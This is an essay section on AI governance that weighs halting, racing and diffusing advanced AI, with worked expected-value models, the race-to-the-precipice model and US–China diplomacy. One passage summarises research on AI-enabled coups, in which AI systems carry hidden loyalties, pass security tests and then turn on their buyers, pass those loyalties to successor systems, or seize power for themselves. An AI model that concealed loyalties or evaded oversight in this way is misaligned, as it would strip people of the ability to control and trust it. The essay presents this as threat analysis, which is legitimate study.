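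Bostrom thinks that being ready for any black ball would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, but that narrower measures can protect against some particular dangers. For example, a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a DNA synthesis machine. The chip rules work on the same principle. Even if the research rules covered 80,000 people, that would be one person in 100,000. Bostrom's argument therefore supports the draft treaty without supporting a surveillance state, as long as dangerous AI needs large numbers of chips.

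In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", because rules designed for unlikely extremes may work badly the rest of the time. The lack of data weakens the vulnerable world hypothesis more than the case for a halt, which requires only that AI be dangerous. But the worry about bad law applies fully to a halt, since an inspectorate with the power to switch off the world's large computers would have that power even if the danger turned out to be small.

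### Caplan's warning

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could be worse than the dangers it is meant to prevent. His 2008 chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, treats a lasting totalitarian world government as a global catastrophe in its own right. In a 2005 Econlib post, he observed that the main totalitarian regimes of the last century did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. A totalitarian world government might not soften or collapse, because it would have no foreign rivals to fear and its subjects would have no freer country to envy or escape to.

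In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that such a government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He warns that people who turn to world government to deal with catastrophic risks may be preparing the way for it.

The draft treaty would leave two rival powers in place, each with a veto and its own spies checking on the other, rather than create a world government. Caplan mainly fears a world with no rivals left, so his objection applies less to this plan. But the two powers could cooperate against everybody else, and either could use its register of chips and researchers against critics at home. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards against such misuse.

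In the debate on pausing AI, Belrose thought a successful treaty would require some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim, who favours regulation, replied that past treaties had mostly done some good and that none had led to tyranny. Alexander calls it silly to worry about world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or by not working. Their account of past treaties is fair, but those treaties may have been harmless partly because their enforcement was incomplete. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting the bomb, and Scher's team says a treaty on superintelligence cannot allow even one such failure. Enforcement that never failed would have to be stronger than that of any treaty on which Manheim and Alexander base their confidence.

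### Temporary and permanent halts

Bostrom says that a vulnerability can close when protection against it becomes affordable. If researchers solved alignment in twenty years, governments could dismantle the controls, and both his argument and Caplan's would favour doing so. The danger is that governments would keep them anyway. Barnett lists bans that began as temporary and became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. Alexander thinks a global police state is unlikely, but he admits that regulators can stop an industry for decades without one, as California has nearly done with house-building. Barnett answers that a ban on AI is different because it allows no exceptions, since an AI trained in Switzerland would defeat a global halt, whereas a house built there doesn't affect California's zoning rules.

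A permanent halt would also have to become more intrusive over time. If the research ban slowed algorithmic progress to 20% a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip after about 15 years, within the life of the halt plan. At 10% a year, this would take 29 years. Chip controls would therefore start out much narrower than general surveillance but get closer to it the longer the halt lasted. Alexander and Barnett agree that the world cannot have both a permanent halt and ordinary computing freedom. Alexander expects governments to give up before they start policing laptops, and thinks that even drastic limits on computing would not delay advanced AI beyond about 2070. Barnett thinks that an indefinite pause would probably need a global police state.

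Bostrom's hypothesis also counts against a permanent halt, because AI may be needed to protect people from other technologies that could destroy civilization. Alexander thinks AI has about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but that a century without it has a more than 50% chance of ending in mass death or severe decline, from causes such as engineered diseases and rising totalitarianism. Spread evenly over the century, that is at least 0.7% a year, close to the 0.8% background risk of extinction at which the halt plan loses its lead in the shared forecast. But much of what he fears is decline, from which people could recover, rather than extinction.

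### How bad despotism would have to be

The starting values give a future under lasting despotism the same worth as a free one. To relax this, let k be the worth of a despotic future, where a free future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. Each plan's score is then its chance of avoiding extinction multiplied by the average worth of the futures in which humanity survives:

- Halt plan: 0.98 × (0.88 + 0.12k)
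- Race plan: 0.85 × (0.90 + 0.10k)
- Diffusion plan: 0.90 × (0.97 + 0.03k)

If k is 0.5, the halt plan scores 0.92, the diffusion plan 0.89 and the race plan 0.81. If k is 0, so that despotism is as bad as extinction, the diffusion plan scores highest at 0.873, and the halt plan scores 0.862. The two plans score the same when k is about 0.12. The race plan is always last, because it carries more risk of both extinction and despotism than the diffusion plan.

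A person would prefer diffusion only if they thought despotism was nearly as bad as extinction. With k at 0.12, eight years under the regime are worth about as much as one free year. Some people have felt this way, as the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" suggests. Most people who lived under Stalin and Mao did not choose death, but many could hope that the regime would end, and people under a lasting despotism would have much less hope of that.

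The answer depends heavily on the forecast that the halt plan carries a 12% chance of despotism. The table varies that probability and keeps the other numbers the same. A negative k means a despotic future is worse than no future.

| Chance of lasting despotism under the halt plan | Diffusion beats halt only if k is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | −2.6 |
| 8% | −0.6 |
| 12% | 0.12 |
| 15% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.53 |
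| 30% | 0.70 |

The halt plan's 12% chance of despotism is a belief about how governments would behave. Two people who both set k at 0.3 would choose different plans if one put the chance at 12% and the other at 15%. Alexander and Belrose could disagree about a halt for this reason alone, even if they hated tyranny equally. Scher and colleagues would put the chance below 12%. If it were no higher than the diffusion plan's 3%, the halt plan would stay ahead at every k from 0 to 1.

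The case for a halt also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the whole 12% chance of despotism comes from the enforcement system and builds up over the twenty years at a steady rate of about 0.64% a year. A fifty-year halt would then carry a 27% chance of despotism, and a hundred-year halt 47%. If the extinction risk stayed at 2%, the break-even k would rise to 0.67 for the fifty-year halt and 0.82 for the hundred-year one. Someone who thinks a despotic future is worth half as much as a free one would support the twenty-year halt and oppose the fifty-year one.

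These scores leave out the ordinary burden of inspections and research bans in futures that stay free. With k at 0.5, that burden would have to reduce a free future's value by about 4% to erase the halt plan's lead. Twenty years of controls could hardly reduce the value of a future lasting many centuries by that much, though they might for someone who counts only the people alive now.

How long the despotism lasts also affects k. On the impersonal view, a tyranny that lasted a thousand years and then fell would destroy at most 0.1% of the value of a million-year future, so k would be at least 0.999. Only a regime that lasted for most of humanity's future could bring k near 0.12. If only people alive today count, a regime that outlasts them is as bad as a permanent one.

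## Concentrated and dispersed control of advanced AI

Each plan's risk of ending in despotism depends heavily on who controls advanced AI once it is built. That could be one company or government project, one state, several states acting together, or millions of people running their own systems. A halt only postpones the question of who gets control. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would end with a single project, so control would still be concentrated, though many governments would be watching it.

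### Why a race plan concentrates control

Plans to win a race to advanced AI depend on keeping a lead, and sharing the technology shrinks that lead. Each additional company that has the best model gives a rival's spies another target, and chips split among five projects train a weaker model than the same chips pooled in one. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of the leading effort, much as it ran the Manhattan Project.

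A large lead also gives a project more time for caution. A project two years ahead can spend a year on alignment and still finish first, which a project two months ahead cannot do. In response to the fear of tyranny, Aschenbrenner says he would rather trust superintelligence to an elected government, checked by courts and a legislature, than to the head of a start-up. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that because AI is unlike earlier technologies, the United States and the West must keep control of its direction.

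These defences assume that the leader will use its lead to be cautious and that the usual checks on government will still work after superintelligence arrives. If either assumption fails, the leader can use the same lead to do as it likes.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear policy, for attempts to limit how many people can get powerful AI. Examples include licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They think such limits make society brittle. If safety depends on a few companies keeping their models secure, a single theft or alignment failure can defeat it. Products that run on the same model also share its weaknesses, much as Microsoft Windows computers shared the flaws that let worms spread among them in the 2000s. Only researchers inside those few companies could study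 the strongest models closely enough to make them safer.

Resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, usually leaves control at the lowest possible level, with users and the organisations that deploy AI before developers or governments. A developer who distrusts users might instead have the model decide whether each request is malicious, and let it read people's search histories to help it judge. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this self-defeating, because autonomy and access to data are what would make a superintelligence powerful.

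In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, the hard-to-get material that nuclear weapons need, and that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would have to license releases, restrict open models and perhaps limit where researchers can move, and the next powerful technology would bring demands for more restrictions.

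The claim about bottlenecks is right that chips limit who can make new models, but they limit the use of released models much less. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips, which is why the draft treaty concentrates on them. But once somebody publishes a model, people can copy it and run it on far less hardware, and inspectors cannot recall it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. Fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unexpected inputs, have been better than people at this for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders can see inside their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down leading shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real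 risk now. They also accept that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run. A few months' delay could be useful if hospitals used it to repair their software, so restriction and resilience can work together for a while.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, also wants to spread control, but he takes the danger from superintelligence more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The title of *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", where "differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. He favours technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority, such as air filters, cheap virus tests, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions, and secure software.

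He imagines an outbreak in 2042 of a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid without these defences. Filtered air already slows the virus, and personal air testers warn people when it is present. The outbreak ends within two months without any government having to order people to stay at home, though only about 60% of people follow the basic advice.

Buterin's view combines defence, decentralisation and acceleration, and he explains it by considering what happens when one of them is dropped. Spreading powerful technology without defence leaves everyone open to attack, which leads either to catastrophe or to a protector who uses the danger to take permanent control. Dropping decentralisation means trusting a central authority that may itself cause the harm. His examples from Covid include the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.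 Dropping acceleration gives up large benefits, and he thinks a slowdown cannot last outside a totalitarian world, because whoever cheats gets ahead. On his account, dispersed control lasts only where defence is easy, and otherwise it can lead to the concentration it was meant to prevent.

The criticism he found most compelling came from people who expect superintelligence within about six years, too soon to build all these defences. In reply, he suggests making users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm, along with the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. For example, industrial AI chips might run only if three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. The signatures would cover every device at once, so the bodies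 could not favour one company over another.

This lets the centre stop AI but not use it. The power is still large, since any one of the three could shut down the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu, 2026) reports that Buterin opposed Sanders's proposal to pause AI data centres because limits could hurt small, decentralised ones, and that he again preferred the ability to make an emergency cut.

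### The danger of spreading dangerous tools

The main objection to dispersal is that some tools might let one person kill millions. If N people hold such a tool, and each has a probability p of trying to use it that way in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table assumes that only one holder in a million would try each year and that holders act independently. The figures are illustrative.

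| People who hold the tool | Chance of an attempt each year | Chance of a successful attack if defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | nearly 100% | 63% |

Going from ten holders to a million multiplies the expected number of attempts by 100,000. To keep the danger the same, defences would have to let through only one attempt in 100,000. That standard is very hard to meet, which is the best argument for limiting the most dangerous abilities to a few holders.

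Supporters of diffusion dispute the premise that an AI model would be such a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone making a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can guard each of these, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also admit that attackers, unlike businesses, do not have to reorganise before they can use AI. Slow adoption may therefore protect jobs without protecting anyone from attack. The disagreement depends on how easily defenders can keep up, which is an empirical question. The answer may differ between software and disease, because a software patch can reach millions of computers in days, while a vaccine takes longer to reach people.

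### How AI could make a coup easier

Concentrating control of advanced AI creates its own danger. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials who will follow orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without that cooperation, including in established democracies.

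One way power could become concentrated is for AI systems to replace the people who could refuse a leader's orders. A head of state might introduce AI soldiers and administrators because they were cheaper or better, and have them trained to obey the head of state alone. Nobody would then be left to refuse an illegal order, even if no one had planned a coup when the replacement began.

The head of an AI project could have its systems trained to serve him secretly while the government believed that it was in charge. Military robots with such a hidden loyalty might pass every security test and then turn on the government that bought them. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

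Exclusive access to the strongest systems is a third way to gain power. With abilities in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy that nobody else had, a few officials or executives could become strong enough to take over the state. If ten rival groups had equally good AI, none would have this advantage, and each could help to block the others.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, sharing the strongest systems with several parties, and buying military AI from several independent developers. A government running a race plan could adopt all of this. But each party that gains access makes secrecy harder, so a planner has to give up some security to get more accountability. The oversight Aschenbrenner trusts also relies partly on officials and soldiers who would obey a court over a president, and AI might replace them.

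A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-Enabled Coups* thinks that a human coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over, not futures in which AI does. The plotters would have to rely on their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to check on them, so misaligned systems could seize power for themselves. If this is right, the hope of preventing an AI takeover is a weaker reason to accept the danger of a coup, and concentrating control may increase extinction risk as well as the risk of despotism.

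### A kind ruler whom nobody can remove

How likely a coup is, and how likely the winner is to be cruel, are questions of belief. How bad it would be to live under a competent, benevolent ruler who answered to nobody is a question of value. Accountability means that people can demand reasons from their rulers and can remove them from power. It is different from safety, since an unaccountable ruler might protect people very well. The despotism row of the shared forecast covers only oppressive regimes, so it leaves out benevolent rulers who are unaccountable.

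A thought experiment can separate the two. Imagine two futures that are equally rich and equally safe from extinction. In one, an authority that nobody can remove governs wisely and kindly, and always will. In the other, people govern themselves and make more mistakes, so accidents kill an extra 800,000 of the world's eight billion people each year. That is one person in 10,000, HSE's limit on risk to the public, and fewer than die in road traffic now.

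Someone who chooses the authority cares about how well people's lives go, and thinks self-government matters because it usually makes lives better. Since the authority in the example already makes lives better, 800,000 deaths a year seem too many to accept for the right to vote. Even in a democracy, a single vote almost never changes who governs.

Someone who chooses self-government thinks that people lose something when they cannot reject their rulers, even if they never want to, just as a happily married person would lose something if divorce became impossible. On this view, people under a kind authority are still unfree, like the slave of Pettit's kind owner. But many people who make this choice may doubt that any ruler would stay kind. That is a good reason to want accountability in the real world, but the example stipulates that the authority stays kind. If they would choose differently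 once they were certain of this, they value accountability as insurance against bad rulers.

People who would choose the authority can support a race plan if they trust the likely winner and think one careful builder is safer than many careless ones. They should still oppose a race that a cruel or incompetent group would probably win. People who would choose self-government have a reason to oppose the race even if the winner would be kind, unless they expect the winner to give its power away. They should also accept somewhat more danger under a diffusion plan, with the amount depending roughly on how many extra accidents they would tolerate.

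A small preference for accountability can change the ranking. When AI halved the death rate and gamma was 1, the race plan scored 199 and the diffusion plan 196. Suppose a race were 30 percentage points (another invented number) more likely than diffusion to end under a kind ruler whom nobody could remove. The race plan would lose its lead if the planner considered that future about 5% worse than a self-governed one.

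### One fear, two plans

Some supporters of a halt and some supporters of diffusion both fear concentrated control. Scher and colleagues expect a handful of people to end up in control without a halt, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect restriction to concentrate control in the same way. According to 80,000 Hours, Buterin's first essay on these ideas won praise both from people who want to speed AI up and from people who want to slow it down. In 2023 Buterin asked people on three platforms whether they would prefer a monopoly on a technology too dangerous for everyone to have, or a ten-year delay. Large majorities preferred the delay whichever monopolist he named. People who answer online polls are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that many would rather wait than trust one owner.

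Advocates of halting AI development and advocates of spreading it widely disagree mostly about what would prevent a monopoly. If the first group to build superintelligence would gain an advantage that nobody could overcome, letting everyone develop AI would only determine which group that was, and someone who feared unaccountable power would want a halt. If many groups could stay close behind the leader and defences could keep pace, the same person would want AI to spread, because an inspectorate strong enough to enforce a halt might itself become a power that nobody could remove.

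## Loyalty to one's country and concern for everyone

People who fear a monopoly on advanced AI often make an exception for their own country. The starting values don't include this exception because they give no weight to who leads, so they leave out the main attraction of the race plan. In the shared forecast, racing raises the chance that one's own country leads from 50% to 80%, assuming humanity survives.

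People may want their own country to lead in advanced AI for two different reasons. One is partiality, which means giving more weight to some people, such as fellow citizens, than to others who have as much at stake. The other is the belief that their country, because it is freer or more careful than its rival, would use advanced AI better for everyone, including foreigners. A person can hold that belief while caring about all people equally.

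People may want a country to lead in advanced AI because they are partial to it or because they expect its leadership to be better for the world. Imagining a different rival can help show which reason someone has. An American who would still want the United States to lead if its closest competitor were Norway is partial. A Norwegian who hopes that the United States stays ahead of China has no compatriots in the contest, so she probably expects American leadership to be better for the world, or at least for Norway. Most supporters of racing never have to choose between the reasons, because they trust the country they love. But evidence about how a powerful government treats foreigners could overturn the forecast that its leadership would be better for the world, while partiality is a value that such evidence wouldn't change.

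In practice, governments favor their own citizens. Replying to critics of his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom remarked that voters and governments care relatively little about what happens to people in other countries. For example, rich countries give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid.

### Whether compatriots may count for more

The political philosopher David Miller argues in *Reasonable Partiality towards Compatriots* (2005) that people have special duties to their compatriots. He thinks a relationship creates such duties if people value it for its own sake, the duties are essential to it, and it does not rest on injustice. Friendship meets all three conditions. The duties are essential to it because someone who treated friends no better than strangers would not really have friends. Miller thinks nationality meets the conditions too, because fellow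 citizens share a history and a public culture, and they could not sustain a national community if they felt no more obligation to each other than to anyone else.

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), the cosmopolitan critic Robert Goodin points out that states often treat their own citizens worse than foreigners. A government may conscript its citizens, for instance, but not people who live elsewhere. This would be strange if citizenship simply made people count for more. Goodin thinks national duties are a way of dividing up the duties that everyone owes to everyone. Hospitals assign each patient to a particular doctor because patients would do badly if every doctor spent a minute with each of them, not because a doctor's own patients matter more. Similarly, states look after their citizens because they are well placed to do it, so people whom no state protects,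 such as refugees, are everybody's responsibility.

Miller's account fits better with how people feel about their countries, but feeling a duty does not prove that they have one. Most compatriots also never meet, which weakens the comparison with friendship.

Neither account gives much support to a dangerous race. Miller accepts that foreigners have basic rights, which a country may not violate to help its own people. Spending money on schools at home instead of hospitals abroad withholds a benefit from foreigners, whereas launching a system with a 15% chance of killing everyone endangers more than seven billion of them. Someone can therefore agree with Miller that Americans should want America to lead and still deny that America has the right to expose the rest of the world to that danger. Supporters of racing can answer that a rival would expose the world to it anyway, which is a reasonable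 reply if the rival is racing and its system would be at least as dangerous.

### What supporters of racing appeal to

Aschenbrenner's case for racing relies on impartial concern for everyone. He warns that "the free world's very survival is at stake", a claim about a way of life in many countries. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan in a more national tone, stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". OpenAI combined the two appeals in its advice on that plan, praising "American-led AI built on democratic principles". Amodei proposed in 2024 that a group of democracies should scale up AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and share the economic benefits with authoritarian countries that became liberal democracies. His plan is meant to benefit people in other countries too, but only on the democracies' terms.

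People who agree on winning the AI race may also disagree about what winning means. Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* identifies four meanings on the American right: military supremacy, diplomatic leverage over countries that need American technology, economic growth from exports, and the spread of American values through cheap American models. Only the last is mainly about how other people will live. The goals also conflict. The Biden administration limited chip exports to preserve American leverage, Sacks scrapped those limits to increase American sales, and both described their policy as a way to win the race.

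A technical lead might not spread American values even if the United States wanted it to. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, gives the example of the internet. American engineers designed it to resist central control, but the Chinese government turned it into a tool of surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies. He also notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wants the United States to compete and fears a world full of cheap Chinese models, which Chinese rules require to "uphold core socialist values". But he thinks Americans have put too much effort into being first and too little into deciding what democratic AI should do.

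If he is right, people who support racing for impartial reasons should worry less about a few months' lead and more about how American AI affects its users. They also have to assume that the United States would remain free after winning, but a small group in control of the leading AI could prevent that.

### Who promoted the race with China

American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies took up the idea of a race. In 2017 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate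 in 2018 that regulation could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign claiming that a California AI safety bill would let China take the lead.

Companies with something to sell were not alone. People worried about catastrophic risks from AI also shaped the Biden administration's view that China must not reach artificial general intelligence first. Some had worked at research centres funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with such risks. (The same foundation, under a new name, is Transformer's main funder, as the article says.)

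People who profit from a claim may still be right, so the evidence about China matters more than the Americans' motives. The Chinese government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, prioritizes spreading AI through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build superintelligence would need. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want to build artificial general intelligence, but their companies have far less money than their American competitors.

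On this evidence, Beijing's plan is closer to diffusion than to a race. But the plan could change, and Beijing might not announce a project it considered militarily decisive. The main American worry also does not depend on Beijing's intentions, because Chinese companies are only months behind and might take the lead if the United States slowed down.

A stronger objection is that racing would be dangerous for the United States even if China did want to win. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that the United States could lose the race, racing could start a war, and the winner could lose control of its AI. The risk of war arises partly because nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge its strength. A government might also fear that its rival would soon be able to find its nuclear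 submarines, and attack before that happened. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat this capability even if the rival had superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis. They want the United States to improve safety at home and through cooperation, and to avoid provoking a race, since China does not yet seem determined to run one.

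### The talks since September 2026

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it "AI".

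In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips, and China objected.

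Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to always keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state outlet Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in writing. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. The same week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

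So far the governments have agreed to exchange information but have not accepted any limit on development. This falls far short of the treaty that Scher and colleagues want, or even Amodei's limits on pace. Trump may find it harder to deliver more, since his party lost both chambers of Congress in November. An incident channel could still reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding.

### Racing to the Precipice

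Hostility between rivals, whatever its cause, can make a race more dangerous for everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) show this with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

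A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. If all teams have the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε then gains and loses as follows:

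- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s × (1 − e), so it gains s × e each time it wins instead of a rival. The expected gain is ε × s × e / μ.
- If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at

s = μ / (e × n)

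or at complete safety if this number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The table gives the results when μ is 1.

| Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% |

Only enmity changes from row to row. The teams' skill and the technology stay the same, and everyone would still hate a disaster, so the teams take more risk only because losing bothers them more.

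Enmity harms teams even by their own standards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later paper on the same model, adds up a team's expected payoff from its own success and its rivals'. This allows a comparison between two teams with e at 1 and two teams with e at 0.5. At 1, each team wins half the time and half of the winning systems cause a disaster, so each has a 25% chance of building an AI that works. If both took the precautions of teams with e at 0.5, each would have a 50% chance. Even a team that placed no value on its rival's success would be better off if both sides acted as though they were less hostile.

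When every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team wins. Suppose it leads the second team by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level at least Δ lower. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team gives up if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can be as safe as Δ/e and still win. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% if e is 1 and 40% if e is 0.5. Aschenbrenner is right that a lead gives a project room to be careful, but how much room also depends on how much the project behind it dreads losing.

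In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about each other's progress. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if the teams know each other's capabilities and zero if no one knows anyone's. This is a problem for a dialogue meant to share information. However, Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust, and trust lowers enmity. Sharing testing methods also reveals less than sharing results.

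The model simplifies heavily by assuming that one team wins everything, all teams are equally hostile, and no team can respond to what the others do along the way. A newer model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets two companies race or pause over time while safety research catches up. When the danger is moderate, the companies can settle into either racing or pacing themselves, depending partly on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely but does not rule out a race, so the companies may need some agreement or signal as well as better research.

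In the model, enmity (e) includes both partiality and an impartial fear that a rival would be tyrannical. An American who cares equally about everyone but expects Chinese leadership to be terrible has a high e, as does a Chinese official who expects the same of American leadership. Both may be sincere, but together they would make the race more dangerous than two indifferent companies would.

### When it matters who leads

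In the shared forecast, let r be the worth of a future in which a rival leads, where a future led by one's own country is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. This is the same quantity as 1 − e. The scores are then:

- Halt plan: 0.98 × (0.5 + 0.5r)
- Race plan: 0.85 × (0.8 + 0.2r)
- Diffusion plan: 0.90 × (0.5 + 0.5r)

The race plan scores higher than the halt plan when r is below about 0.59. When r is 0.5, the race plan scores 0.765, the halt plan 0.735 and the diffusion plan 0.675. The diffusion plan never comes first, because it gives one's own country the same chance of leading as the halt plan but carries more risk of extinction.

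Bringing r down to 0.59 takes a great deal of partiality toward Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people. Suppose Americans would live half as well if China led, and everyone else would live equally well under either leader. Someone who counted all people equally would set r at 0.98. For r to be 0.59, each American would have to count as much as about 100 foreigners. Even if a Chinese lead made American lives worthless, each American would still have to count as much as 16 foreigners.

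Some governments may be that partial. American agencies will approve spending about $10 million to prevent one death at home, while charities can prevent a death in a poor country for a few thousand dollars. But few people would defend favoring compatriots 100 to 1 as a principle. Someone who thinks China leading in AI would make life 41% worse for everybody gets the same r without any partiality. People with moderate loyalties who want to race probably do so mainly because they believe the rival's lead would be worse for everyone.

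### Whether a loyal citizen must favour racing

Some people seem to think that patriotism itself requires racing. To test this, imagine an American who cares only about Americans. If AI kills everyone, it kills every American, so she has a 15% chance of losing everyone she cares about under the race plan and a 2% chance under the halt plan. Her r is how well Americans would live if a rival led, compared with how well they would live if the United States did.

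If she expects the rival to conquer or rule her country, r may be close to 0, and she should favour the race plan on these numbers. If she expects Americans to lose influence and trade but keep governing themselves, r may be 0.8 or 0.9, and she should favour the halt plan. The British became much richer after the United States replaced their country as the leading power, but the United States was a friendly democracy, so the example gives Americans limited comfort about China. Loyalty alone therefore isn't enough to choose between the plans, and she also needs a belief about what the rival would do.

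Her choice also depends on how dangerous the race is. The table varies the race plan's extinction risk and keeps the other numbers the same.

| Extinction risk under the race plan | Race beats halt only if r is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.59 |
| 25% | 0.32 |
| 39% or more | never, unless r is negative |

At a 39% risk, even a citizen who thought a rival's victory as bad as extinction would do better with the halt plan, which gives her country a 50% chance of leading after a safer launch. The race plan also becomes less attractive if the rival speeds up in response. If racing raised the chance of leading only to 65%, the break-even r would fall to 0.32 at a 15% risk, and it would fall further if both sides also cut corners, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A citizen who accepts Rendall's warnings could therefore oppose racing out of loyalty to her country.

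### A country in neither camp

Most people live in countries that will probably not lead under any plan. An Indonesian, for example, would share the extinction risk of an American or Chinese race, but Indonesia would have no prospect of winning it. If she has no preference about which superpower leads, the plans score as they did under the starting values, with the halt plan first. If she strongly prefers one superpower, she would favour its race plan only if she thought a future led by the other was worth less than about 0.59 times as much as one led by her favourite. The threshold is the same for that superpower's citizens.

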